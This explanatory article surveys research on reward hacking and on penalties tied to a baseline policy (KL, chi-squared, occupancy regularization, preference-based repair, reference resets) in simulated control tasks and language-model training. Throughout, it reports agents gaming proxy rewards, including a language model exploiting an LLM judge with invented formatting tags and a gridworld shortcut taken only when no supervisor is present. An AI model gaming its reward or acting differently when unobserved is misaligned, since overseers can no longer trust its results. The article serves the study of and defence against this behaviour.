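The reward in the driving experiments was crude, but an agent that maximized it at least arrived without crashing. Other rewards encourage bad behaviour. Suppose a few self-driving cars share a simulated highway with human drivers, and the designers, who want shorter commutes for everyone, reward the cars for the average speed of all traffic. A car can score very well by stopping permanently on the on-ramp. This keeps the highway fast because nobody behind the car can merge, but it leaves those people stuck on the ramp.

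Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, study this case and four others to find out when a baseline policy can stop an agent from exploiting a flawed reward. In the traffic case, the agent trains on a proxy reward, the average speed. The designers want to maximize the true reward, which is the negative of the average commuting time.

### A proxy that works until the agent optimizes it

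If the designers had rewarded the cars for long commutes, the result would also be terrible, but nobody would call that reward a proxy for short ones. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore require a proxy to correlate with the true reward on the baseline policy's own behaviour. Over the situations and actions in the baseline's occupancy measure, they define

r = average of [(proxy − mean proxy) / σ_proxy] × [(true − mean true) / σ_true],

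where each σ is a standard deviation under the baseline, and r must be above zero. Average speed qualifies because traffic that moves faster usually gets people home sooner. Human drivers hardly ever park on an on-ramp indefinitely, so that situation barely affects the correlation, and the two rewards can disagree about it completely.

Reward hacking then means that an agent trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the baseline policy does. An earlier definition by Skalse and colleagues was so strict that only a rescaled copy of the true reward counted as unhackable. The newer definition is easier to apply, but if the baseline is poor, an agent can fall far short of what the designers wanted without its behavior counting as reward hacking.

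### A lower bound on the true reward

The definition suggests a remedy: let the agent optimize the proxy, but penalize it for going where the baseline seldom goes. Laidlaw and colleagues measure this with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between occupancy measures, scaled so that the entries of each measure add up to 1:

χ²(agent‖baseline) = sum over s and a of [ρ_agent(s, a) − ρ_baseline(s, a)]² / ρ_baseline(s, a).

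Because χ² divides by the baseline's share, it heavily penalizes an agent for entering situations that are rare under the baseline. Suppose a patient's blood glucose is too high 1% of the time under the baseline policy and 10% of the time under the agent. With only two categories, high and not high, χ² is 0.82 and KL(agent‖baseline) is 0.14. If the baseline's share were 0.01%, χ² would be about 100 and the KL divergence 0.60. Making the situation a hundred times rarer under the baseline multiplies χ² by 122 and KL by about 4, so a limit on χ² also restricts such situations more tightly than a limit on KL.

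Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the change in true reward:

(true gain) / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [(proxy gain) / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Each gain is the agent's average reward per step minus the baseline's, with later steps discounted. Suppose r is 0.8, χ² is 0.25 and the agent has raised the proxy by 0.4 standard deviations. The bound is (0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.125, so the true reward has risen by at least 0.125 standard deviations. If the proxy had risen by only 0.2, the bound would be −0.125, and the agent might be worse than the baseline.

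The proof bounds the part of the proxy that the true reward does not account for. With both rewards in standard units, this error is the proxy minus r times the true reward. On the baseline's behaviour, its average is zero and its variance is 1 − r². When the agent visits different situations, the average error can grow, but by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it can't exceed √((1 − r²) × χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that amount must reflect a real improvement.

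Rearranging the bound gives the training objective:

maximize proxy reward − λ × √χ², with λ = σ_proxy × √(1 − r²).

The penalty shrinks as the proxy improves. The theorem relies on the situations a policy visits because the policy's average reward, like its expected constraint cost, is a sum over its occupancy measure.

The guarantee is limited because designers need r to set λ, and finding r requires judging the true reward on at least some of the baseline's behaviour. A learned reward makes this easier. If its mean squared error on that behaviour is at most 10% of the true reward's variance, r is at least 0.9. The agent also can't enter any situation the baseline never visits, because χ² would then be infinite. This rules out some real improvements as well as harmful new behaviour.

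More seriously, the bound may never rise above zero. Copying the baseline exactly gives a bound of zero, so an agent that maximizes the objective won't do worse than the baseline. But Laidlaw and colleagues construct problems in which some permitted policy improves both rewards and the bound still can't guarantee any improvement. Even when the bound is positive, it can't guarantee much improvement if the proxy is weak. At a χ² of 0.25, the most it can guarantee is 0.25 standard deviations when r is 0.8, and 0.08 when r is 0.3.

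### Small changes in dose, large changes in glucose

In the glucose task, an agent controls the insulin for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward is a standard measure of health risk, while the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin. An agent trained on the proxy has an incentive to give slightly less insulin at each step. This barely affects a penalty on action probabilities, because each dose is close to the baseline's. But the effects on blood glucose accumulate. If each reduced dose left glucose 0.1 milligrams per decilitre higher and nothing corrected it, 1,000 doses would raise a reading from 100 to 200. Laidlaw and colleagues plot a policy of this kind, which gives doses close to the baseline's but typically leaves glucose far outside the healthy range.

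They also prove that this weakness is general. For almost any way of measuring and scaling the difference in action probabilities, some environment lets an agent improve its penalized score while its true reward falls below the baseline's. Their construction centers on a good state and a bad state, where the bad state can't lead back to the good one and the proxy reward is higher in the bad state. Suppose the baseline leaves the good state with probability 1% at each step, the agent leaves with probability 2%, and γ is 0.99. KL(agent‖baseline) is then only 0.004 nats at each step in the good state. Yet of the discounted time spent in these two states, the baseline spends half in the bad one and the agent spends two thirds.

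As γ approaches 1 and the leaving probabilities shrink to match, the penalty per step approaches zero, but the agent still spends about two thirds of its time in the bad state. A strict KL budget for a whole episode would be harder to evade, because the divergence in this example adds up to about 0.13 nats. The usual penalty weighs the small divergence at each step against the proxy reward that the agent keeps collecting.

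### Estimating where the agent has been

A program can compute the KL divergence between two sets of action probabilities directly. It usually can't compute an occupancy measure, because there are too many possible situations to count visits to each. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio of the two occupancy measures with a discriminator, a neural network that learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the baseline's. Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), repeats four steps:

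1. Run the agent and the baseline policy in the simulator and record both.
2. Train the discriminator to tell which policy produced each recorded situation and action.
3. Use its output to estimate χ² and subtract a penalty from the proxy reward at every step.
4. Update the agent with PPO on the reduced reward.

A perfectly trained discriminator outputs d, the logarithm of the ratio ρ_agent / ρ_baseline. The penalty at each step is

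(λ / √χ²) × (eᵈ − 1).

If λ is 0.1 and the estimated χ² is 4, the penalty for a situation that the agent reaches five times as often as the baseline is 0.05 × (5 − 1) = 0.2. If the agent reaches it fifty times as often, the penalty is 0.05 × (50 − 1) = 2.45. There is no penalty for situations that both policies visit equally often. In the KL version, the penalty is λ × d, which rises much more slowly.

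In the glucose task, the discriminator's output closely matched ratios computed directly, but training was still unstable without an upper limit on the penalty. In the epidemic task, this limit was 0.1 per step, not much more than the proxy's standard deviation of 0.08. Even the most unusual situation could therefore reduce the agent's reward only a little at each step, whereas the theorem assumes a penalty with no upper limit. Raising or lowering the limits tenfold made little difference to the results.

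ORPO also has to let the agent reach unusual situations before it can penalize them, so this training belongs in a simulator.

### Clones of programs and governments

Laidlaw and colleagues made the baseline by behavioural cloning in three of their five tasks. In traffic, the demonstrator was the Intelligent Driver Model, the same rules that Cornelisse and colleagues used for traffic that reacts. In glucose monitoring, it was a conventional feedback controller with settings from the simulator's original designers. The epidemic baseline imitated a mixture of hand-written COVID-19 strategies and strategies that governments had used, so it was the only one of the three with a direct human source.

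In the epidemic task, the agent sets the level of lockdown based on test results, and the proxy reward omits the political cost of the agent's decisions. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) use the same simulators in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* and write that an unpenalized agent keeps restrictions high in this task even when few people are infected.

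In the fourth task, a language model answers single prompts. Its baseline had learned from example answers, and both of its rewards come from networks trained to score answers by human preference, a small one for the proxy reward and a much larger one for the true reward. In the fifth task, a robot waters tomatoes on a grid. Standing in a sprinkler makes all the tomatoes appear watered, which earns proxy reward but no true reward. The baseline for this task came from reinforcement learning on the true reward instead of imitation, with a 10% chance of a random action added so that the agent had something to improve.

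### Actions against visits, KL against χ²

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the weight reported as best for each penalty. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline policy itself | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
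| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on situations visited | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| χ² on situations visited | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| KL on situations and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| χ² on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
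| True reward, no penalty | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than its baseline. In the glucose task, the agent's health penalty was more than eight times as large as the baseline's.

The evidence for penalizing visits is strongest in that same task. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 21 combinations of divergence and weight for the action penalty, and none beat the baseline. The χ² penalty on situations and actions closed 86% of the gap between the baseline and an agent trained on the true reward. The advantage was smaller in traffic, where penalizing visits closed 84% of the gap and the ordinary KL penalty on actions closed 70%. In the epidemic task, even the best penalty closed only about a fifth of the gap, though the action penalties closed almost none of it. An agent kept from reward hacking can therefore still perform much worse than one trained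 on the true reward.

The case for χ² over KL is less clear. In the epidemic task, KL on situations gave the best median, though its results varied more between runs. In the traffic task, χ² on situations alone barely improved on the baseline. KL had a better median, but its standard deviation was 22,600, which suggests that some runs still blocked the ramp. χ² has a clearer advantage in the tomato task, although the main results understate KL's performance. The full list includes a median of 7.62 for KL on situations at a different weight, which is better than the reported 7.07 but still well below the 9.07 for χ².

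For the language model, the two kinds of penalty are the same, because the whole answer counts as one action and no further situation follows. When another language model compared the trained models' answers with the baseline's, it chose the χ² model's answers 52.8% of the time in the median run and the KL model's 51.5%. The bigger difference was in reliability, as one of the five KL runs won only 11.9% of its comparisons, while the worst χ² run won 52.0%. Laidlaw and colleagues did not report a run on the true reward for this task because a language model could also exploit the larger scoring network.

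A weakness in all these comparisons is that the researchers chose the weight by looking at the true reward, which designers can't do if they can't measure that reward. With χ² on situations and actions, only three of the seven weights tried in the glucose task beat the baseline. The median true reward was −164,000 at the smallest weight and −113,300 at the largest, both worse than the baseline's −72,600.

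In that last result, the theorem's guarantee did not carry over to the trained agent, because PPO does not find an exact maximum of the objective and the discriminator only estimates the divergence. The largest weight equalled σ_proxy, which is at least as large as the theorem requires for any correlation, so an agent that maximized the objective exactly would have done no worse than the baseline.

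### When no weight separates the good policy from the bad

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested whether a suitable weight exists at all. For each of four gridworlds, they trained three policies:

- a frozen safe policy, trained where the loophole was missing
- a hacking policy, trained on the observed reward with the loophole present
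- an intended policy, trained on the true reward

They then scored each policy as

observed reward − λ × divergence of its occupancy measure from the frozen policy's,

and asked whether any positive λ would rank the intended policy above both of the others. Suppose the frozen policy earns 10, the intended one 12 and the hacking one 30, with divergences of 0, 2 and 3. The intended policy beats the frozen one only if λ is below 1, but it beats the hacking one only if λ is above 18. No weight does both. If the hacking policy's divergence were 30, any λ between about 0.65 and 1 would work. The penalty succeeds only when the hack is much stranger than the improvement, relative to what each one earns.

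Each gridworld contains a familiar kind of loophole. In one, the agent should push a box upwards but can earn a false bonus at the bottom. Another has a shortcut that is penalised only when a supervisor is present. The third is a tomato-watering task, and the fourth has a switch that makes worthless rocks appear more valuable than diamonds. The table gives the share of ten training seeds for which at least one weight worked. "Soft" policies favour actions with higher estimated values, while "greedy" ones take the action with the highest estimated value, except for a 5% chance of choosing at random.

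| Policies and divergence | Box | Absent supervisor | Tomatoes | Rocks and diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Greedy, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A suitable weight existed in 42 of the 160 cases, and it could differ from seed to seed. No suitable weight existed for rocks and diamonds.

Opryshko and colleagues trained their frozen policy with DDQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm, so these results don't directly test an imitated baseline. The arithmetic would be the same for a clone, however, because it depends only on each policy's reward and its distance from the baseline. A more important limitation is that the test ranks only three finished policies. Training could find a fourth that improves on the frozen policy without hacking, even if it falls short of the intended one. The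 results are also consistent with the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues, which guarantees only that the agent will do no worse than the baseline. A heavy enough penalty can achieve that by preventing any change.

Baseline quality probably explains much of the difference between the two tomato experiments. ORPO worked well when the baseline already watered tomatoes competently and made only random mistakes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that such penalties generally need a good baseline, because a penalty weak enough to let the agent improve on a poor baseline may also let it exploit the reward.

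### Rejecting experience that would lead to hacking

Opryshko and colleagues propose an alternative, Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), which controls what the agent learns from instead of using a baseline policy. Whenever the agent observes a reward that differs noticeably from its prediction, MCVL makes two temporary copies of the agent and trains one with the new experience and the other without it. It then simulates both copies and scores them with the agent's current estimates of reward and value. If learning from the experience would lower the score, MCVL discards the experience and restarts the episode.

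In the box task, for example, the agent first learns that pushing the box up is good, and later finds the false bonus. The copy that trains on the bonus starts returning to it and pushes the box down. This is worse by the agent's current estimates, so the agent keeps the bonus out of its training data.

MCVL performed nearly as well as an agent trained on the true reward in all four gridworlds and in three simulated robot tasks with false bonuses. It mainly requires early experience free of reward hacking. For the gridworlds, this experience came from versions without the loophole. For the robots, random actions were enough because they rarely triggered the bonuses. Without such experience, MCVL exploited the reward in the box task, as an ordinary agent did.

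The method also needs a way to predict the consequences of actions. Nearly all the experiments used the true simulator for scoring, and a learned model replaced it successfully only in the box task. In the tomato task, Opryshko and colleagues had to supply a model that tracked which tomatoes were really watered, which supplies much of the answer. Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long in the robot tasks.

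The clean early data may matter more than the screening. When the researchers removed the screening and kept only the reward estimates learned from that data, the agent still matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, but it hacked the reward in the absent-supervisor task. MCVL also can't correct a flaw in the early data. If the agent has learned from the start to value the boosts in a boat race, it will keep accepting experience that leads it to collect boosts instead of finishing the race.

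### Repairing the reward with comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the baseline policy to find and correct mistakes in the proxy reward. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), first trains an agent on the proxy. A person then sees pairs of episodes, one from the agent and one from the baseline, and chooses the better episode in each pair. From these choices, a neural network learns a correction to add to the proxy, and a new agent trains on the corrected reward. The process then repeats.

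The network learns from a standard model of preference, in which

P(person prefers episode 1) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(total reward of episode 1 − total reward of episode 2)]).

Many corrections could fit the same choices, so PBRR is designed to learn small, targeted ones. When the proxy ranked a pair correctly, training pushes the correction towards zero. When it ranked the pair wrongly, training tends to lower the reward of the worse episode rather than raise the reward of the better one. If an agent stands in the sprinkler while the baseline waters three tomatoes, the correction should lower the reward for standing in the sprinkler and leave the reward for watering tomatoes unchanged.

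The baseline's episodes are important for finding such errors. A comparison method that asked only about the agent's own episodes got stuck in the tomato task. In all of those episodes the agent headed for the sprinkler, and in the better ones it passed more tomatoes on the way. The method therefore learned to reward those few tomatoes and never explored the other half of the grid.

PBRR can use a much weaker baseline than a penalty can. Its traffic and glucose baselines were cloned from only a handful of demonstrations, and its tomato baseline had learned to water only some of the plants. Agents trained on the repaired rewards beat their baselines in all four tasks. They also outperformed agents trained with an occupancy penalty, even though Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the true reward to choose that penalty's form and weight. PBRR still matched or outperformed the comparison methods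 when the baseline was a randomly initialized policy.

The method requires human judgment and repeated training. Each round used 361 comparisons in the traffic and tomato tasks, 1,521 in the glucose task and 6,241 in the epidemic task. A program made these comparisons using the true reward, with some random error, because paying experts to make so many would have been too expensive. Real people would have to compare whole epidemics or long stretches of a patient's treatment, and they may be less consistent than the program. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that an agent whose policy has stopped changing between rounds does at least as well as the baseline, but the proof assumes error-free comparisons of every pair of episodes the two policies can produce. In the glucose task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the patient's results worse again.

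## Language models trained with a penalty for leaving the baseline

Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model task was a small-scale version of how developers train chatbots. Recently, some developers have removed the KL penalty, and others have begun replacing the baseline policy several times during training.

### How a text predictor becomes a baseline

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The situation is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. In training, the model first learns to predict each next token in a huge collection of text. This is behavioural cloning, with the writers of the text as demonstrators.

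At this stage the model can continue a document but may not answer a question, so developers train it further on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. For example, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 models for two passes over answers that people had written. One copy of the fine-tuned model then becomes the agent, and a frozen copy becomes the baseline policy, usually called the reference model. According to *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025), developers training on human preferences almost always use this initial fine-tuned model as the reference. It contributes fluency, a tendency to follow instructions, and guidance on which responses are reasonable, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

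The proxy reward comes from a second network, the reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. To keep the agent from exploiting the reward model's errors, training again maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(agent‖baseline).

As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the answer, while the penalty applies to each token:

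penalty for a token = β × [ln(agent's probability) − ln(baseline's probability)].

If the agent gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the baseline gives it 0.1, the penalty is β × ln 5, or about 1.61β. When a token is less likely under the agent than under the baseline, the penalty is negative and slightly increases the reward.

### A rare bad reply

For any one prompt, this objective has an exact solution, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives in closed form:

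best probability of a reply = baseline probability × exp(reward / β) / Z.

Z is the sum of baseline probability × exp(reward / β) over all possible replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, one can rewrite the objective as

β × ln Z − β × KL(agent‖best policy).

The agent can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if the agent matches the best policy exactly.

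Suppose the baseline gives a bad reply with probability 0.001, and the reward model mistakenly scores that reply 1 and every other reply 0. If β is 0.5, the bad reply's weight is 0.001 × exp(2) = 0.0074, while the other replies keep their combined weight of 0.999. The bad reply's new probability is 0.0074 / 1.0064, or 0.7%. If β is 0.1, its weight is 0.001 × exp(10) = 22, and its probability is 22 / 23, or 96%.

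| β | Probability of the bad reply | KL(agent‖baseline) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.008 nats |
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.51 nats |
| 0.1 | 96% | 6.4 nats |

The bad reply becomes more likely than all the others combined once β falls below about 0.145. Making the reply much rarer under the baseline lowers this threshold surprisingly little, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the reply's baseline probability. If the baseline gave the reply once in a billion answers instead of once in a thousand, the threshold would fall only to about 0.048.

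The penalty is the same for a good departure from the baseline and an equally unusual bad one, as with the helicopter's routes and dives. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) therefore concludes that, in training with automatic checkers, reward hacking is sure to stay rare only if it is rare under the baseline and the KL divergence is small. With a divergence of at most 0.02 nats, a bad reply that the baseline gives 0.1% of the time can rise to about 1.2%, and one that it gives 10% of the time can rise to about 16%.

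### True reward that rises and then falls

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward changes as an agent moves away from its baseline. Paying people to judge every version of the agent would have cost too much, so they replaced human judgment with the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they trained agents on the proxies and measured the gold reward those agents earned.

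The proxy reward kept climbing, but the gold reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of KL(agent‖baseline), the results fitted

gold reward = d × (a − b × ln d),

where the baseline scores 0, and a and b depend on the proxy. From this formula, the gold reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). It drops back to the baseline's level at e times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the agent could go further before the decline began.

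Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any the proxy had learned to score. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even after extra words stop helping.

For a given divergence from the baseline, agents trained with the KL penalty earned more proxy reward than agents trained without it, but no more gold reward. The penalty stopped the agent earlier on the same curve of gold reward against divergence, as ending training sooner would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings. Their gold reward also came from a model, so the experiment would not reveal errors that model shared with the proxies.

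They also found that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimization methods. The simplest way to exploit a reward model is to sample n answers from the baseline and keep the one with the highest score. This gives a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, or only 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 answers. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger divergence for a similar improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be much too loose for another.

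The same curve appeared in methods that skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization, for example, rearranges the exact solution above so that a language model can train directly on pairs of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 formula predicted how often GPT-4 preferred such a model's answers, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline. It is less clear how the amount of preference data affects the curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the data but found no explicit law for it, and treats the data and the KL budget as two separate limits.

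### When errors have heavy tails

The bad reply in the worked example had a reward of only 1, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens if a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. The paper treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and studies the error's tail, which is the probability that the error exceeds some large value t. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than every decaying exponential as t grows.

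If the proxy reward's error has a heavy tail, an agent can earn arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the baseline. It can do this by very rarely producing replies that the proxy greatly overrates. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the baseline, and the agent raises that probability to 10/t. The overrated replies then add at least 10 to its average proxy reward, whatever t is.

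| Threshold t | Baseline's probability | Agent's probability | KL, heavy tail | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 nats | 10.0 nats |

The last column shows the same trick when the error exceeds t with probability exp(−t). The replies are then so rare under the baseline that the agent can't get them cheaply. (The χ² divergence stays near 100 in both rows of the heavy-tailed case, so a penalty on it would be harder to avoid in this way.)

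If the error is heavy-tailed, the agent may earn no more true reward than the baseline, because it gives ordinary replies nearly all the time. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit.

Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models. They used each to score 30,000 random token strings, and used one to score 16,000 strings written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one plot was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The best one scored about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence from the baseline and raise the average score by about 0.02 points.

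They proved that the catastrophe is possible, but their experiments found little sign of it. The proof shows that catastrophic policies exist, not that training would find them, and a reward with a fixed maximum rules them out. The reassuring theorem is limited by its assumption that errors are unrelated to true quality. A reward model that overrates long answers breaks that assumption, and Gao and colleagues' curves fell even though nothing suggests that their reward models' errors were heavy-tailed.

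### Dropping the penalty when a program can check the answer

Much recent training uses problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. A program compares the agent's final answer with the correct one, so there is no reward model to exploit. A reliable checker makes the KL penalty less urgent for safety, in the limited sense of preventing reward hacking. It does not help with the penalty's other purpose, stability, which means keeping training from breaking down or getting stuck.

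*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, is a widely copied example of training without the penalty. The paper argues that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point, so the penalty is unnecessary. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 50% on a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 30% when trained with GRPO, a standard algorithm that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt.

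*DAPO* attributes the 20-point improvement to five other changes, such as skipping problems that the model always or never solves. It gives no separate result for removing the penalty, so the improvement is not evidence against the penalty. *UloRL* (2025) follows *DAPO* in dropping the penalty, and *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) sets β to 0 for rule-based rewards. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models also dropped the penalty for such rewards, while the developers of the Kimi models kept it for stability.

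All of these developers publish their methods. The *DAPO* paper says that OpenAI's o1 announcement and DeepSeek's R1 report concealed key training details, which made the results hard to reproduce. Published methods may therefore be a poor guide to how developers train closed models.

Ackermann and colleagues ran the comparison that the *DAPO* paper lacks. They trained two small Qwen models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) on school mathematics problems. In half the runs, fixed rules set the reward by checking the answer and its format. In the other half, another small language model graded each response from 1 to 5 against the correct answer. The table gives the percentage of test problems that the trained model actually solved.

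| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rules | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Model as judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Model as judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

When fixed rules determined the reward, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and barely changed the larger one's. When the judge determined the reward, agents trained without a penalty learned to exploit the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags, and the larger model ended up solving almost nothing. The penalty prevented this collapse in the larger model. This is direct evidence that the penalty can prevent reward hacking, although it comes from small models, with only one run of the larger one.

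The last column is their own alternative, which has no baseline policy. It penalizes the squared size of the reward's gradient, which favors policies whose reward barely changes when the model's parameters change slightly. They argue that exploitable errors tend to be narrow peaks in the reward, which the penalty avoids. This method did best in all four rows, but they acknowledge that it could lead the agent into a broad region where the reward is wrong.

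An automatic check can also be less reliable than it looks. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes a model that earned reward for reasoning in the language of the question. When asked a mathematics question in Thai, the model reasoned in a barely readable mixture that included English and Chinese, yet the language detector rated the response as more than 99.999% Thai. How safe it is to drop the penalty therefore depends on how reliable the checker is, and most of what people want from a chatbot is much harder to check than the correctness of an answer.

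### Very small penalties

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, kept the penalty when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model at NVIDIA on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and following instructions. They argued that the reasons for removing it apply mainly to models that have not been trained on example answers. Their model could already reason coherently, and they considered that ability worth preserving.

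The main concern was entropy collapse, in which the agent settles early on a narrow set of answers. GRPO learns from differences between answers to the same prompt, so once the answers are all alike, it has little to learn from. Without a penalty, entropy fell sharply and stayed low. A penalty with β set to 0.0001 reduced the collapse, as did two methods that don't use a baseline.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a β of 0.001 for a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning alone. Coefficients this small can steady training, but they hardly limit how far a reward can move the model from its baseline. In the exact solution with β at 0.001, a bad reply with a reward of 1 receives most of the probability unless its baseline probability is below about 10⁻⁴³⁴. Real training stops long before the exact solution, and GRPO rescales the rewards, so this calculation does not predict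 how a trained model will behave. It does show why stable training at these settings is not evidence of safety.

### Moving the baseline during training

As the agent improves, it diverges further from a fixed baseline, and the penalty may come to outweigh the reward. To prevent this, ProRL, a training method from 2025, replaces the baseline with a copy of the current agent when progress stalls, which returns the penalty to zero. *DeepSeek-R1* reset the baseline every 400 steps in its 32-billion-parameter example.

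Liu and colleagues reset both the baseline and the optimizer's running record of past updates. When they extended their first training run without a reset, the model's score on competitive programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset, scores began to rise again. Over the whole training process, average accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 13.9 in coding. But they also changed the data, the reward and the number of sampled answers between runs, so the gains can't be credited to the resets alone.

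*ARMOR* (2026) offers a cleaner test. It compares training without resets to training with resets every 80, 120 or 160 steps, and all three schedules reached a higher peak. *Progressive Code-Switching* also reports a substantial drop without resets, but its developers removed the KL penalty at the same time. They say they used both to keep late training stable.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also give a theoretical argument for resets in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. They construct a problem in which the baseline gives the best reply reasonably often, but ordinary training makes that reply exponentially rare even as the average reward rises steadily. Recovering it then takes exponentially many steps. A fixed KL penalty doesn't help, because a penalty weak enough to let the agent become nearly optimal is also too weak to stop the best reply from disappearing along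 the way. Resets allow a strong penalty in each round, so the agent advances in small moves. The best reply here is the one with the highest reward, so if the reward is flawed, the theory applies equally to reaching a reply that exploits the flaw.

Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on summarizing Reddit posts, a task where reward hacking was possible. They used a larger reward model's scores as the true reward, as in the 2022 experiments. When the agent was a model with 1 billion parameters, its summary scored higher than the human-written one 62% of the time with a fixed baseline and 78% with resets. Resets also helped two of the three other models they tried. None of the penalty strengths tested with a fixed baseline did as well as resets. On a broader set of chat prompts, though, resets beat the ordinary penalty for only one of three model sizes.

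The summary results are surprising because, in theory, resets only weaken the penalty. If every round reached its exact solution, i rounds with coefficient β would end at the same policy as one round with β/i. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that long training between resets leads the agent to flatter regions of the reward, where the proxy is more accurate. Their measurements support this, but the explanation depends on how real training falls short of the exact solution.

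The exact solution shows that the penalty can fail to keep an agent safe when training is repeated with an updated baseline. In the earlier example, one round with β at 0.5 raised the probability of the bad reply from 0.1% to 0.7%. If the agent then becomes the new baseline and training repeats, the probability rises to 5%, 29%, 75% and 96% by the fifth round. Each round moves the agent at most 0.5 nats from its latest baseline, but after five rounds it is 6.4 nats from the original model, which was trained to imitate people. Developers could still track the divergence from that original model, but a penalty based only on the latest baseline does not limit it.

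## When the baseline is only a prediction of a trusted person

Even a baseline policy that stays fixed during training is only a prediction of what people would do. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes a KL limit unreliable for controlling very capable agents. A person may be certain never to do some harmful thing, but records of that person's behavior can't establish this with certainty, so a program trained on them gives the harmful thing a small probability. An agent that maximizes reward can exploit that probability while staying close to the baseline.

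### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Suppose the baseline policy is a program that handles a company's email by imitating an employee. The program could delete the whole archive, which the employee would never do. It has seen a limited number of records and gives deletion a probability of 1%. An agent then copies the program exactly.

- KL(employee‖imitator) = ln(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01
- KL(agent‖imitator) = 0
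- KL(agent‖employee) = infinite

Cohen and colleagues use a two-outcome case like this one to prove that two small KL divergences place no limit on the third. KL divergence differs in this way from ordinary distance. If one town is 5 km from a second, and the second is 5 km from a third, the first and third are at most 10 km apart.

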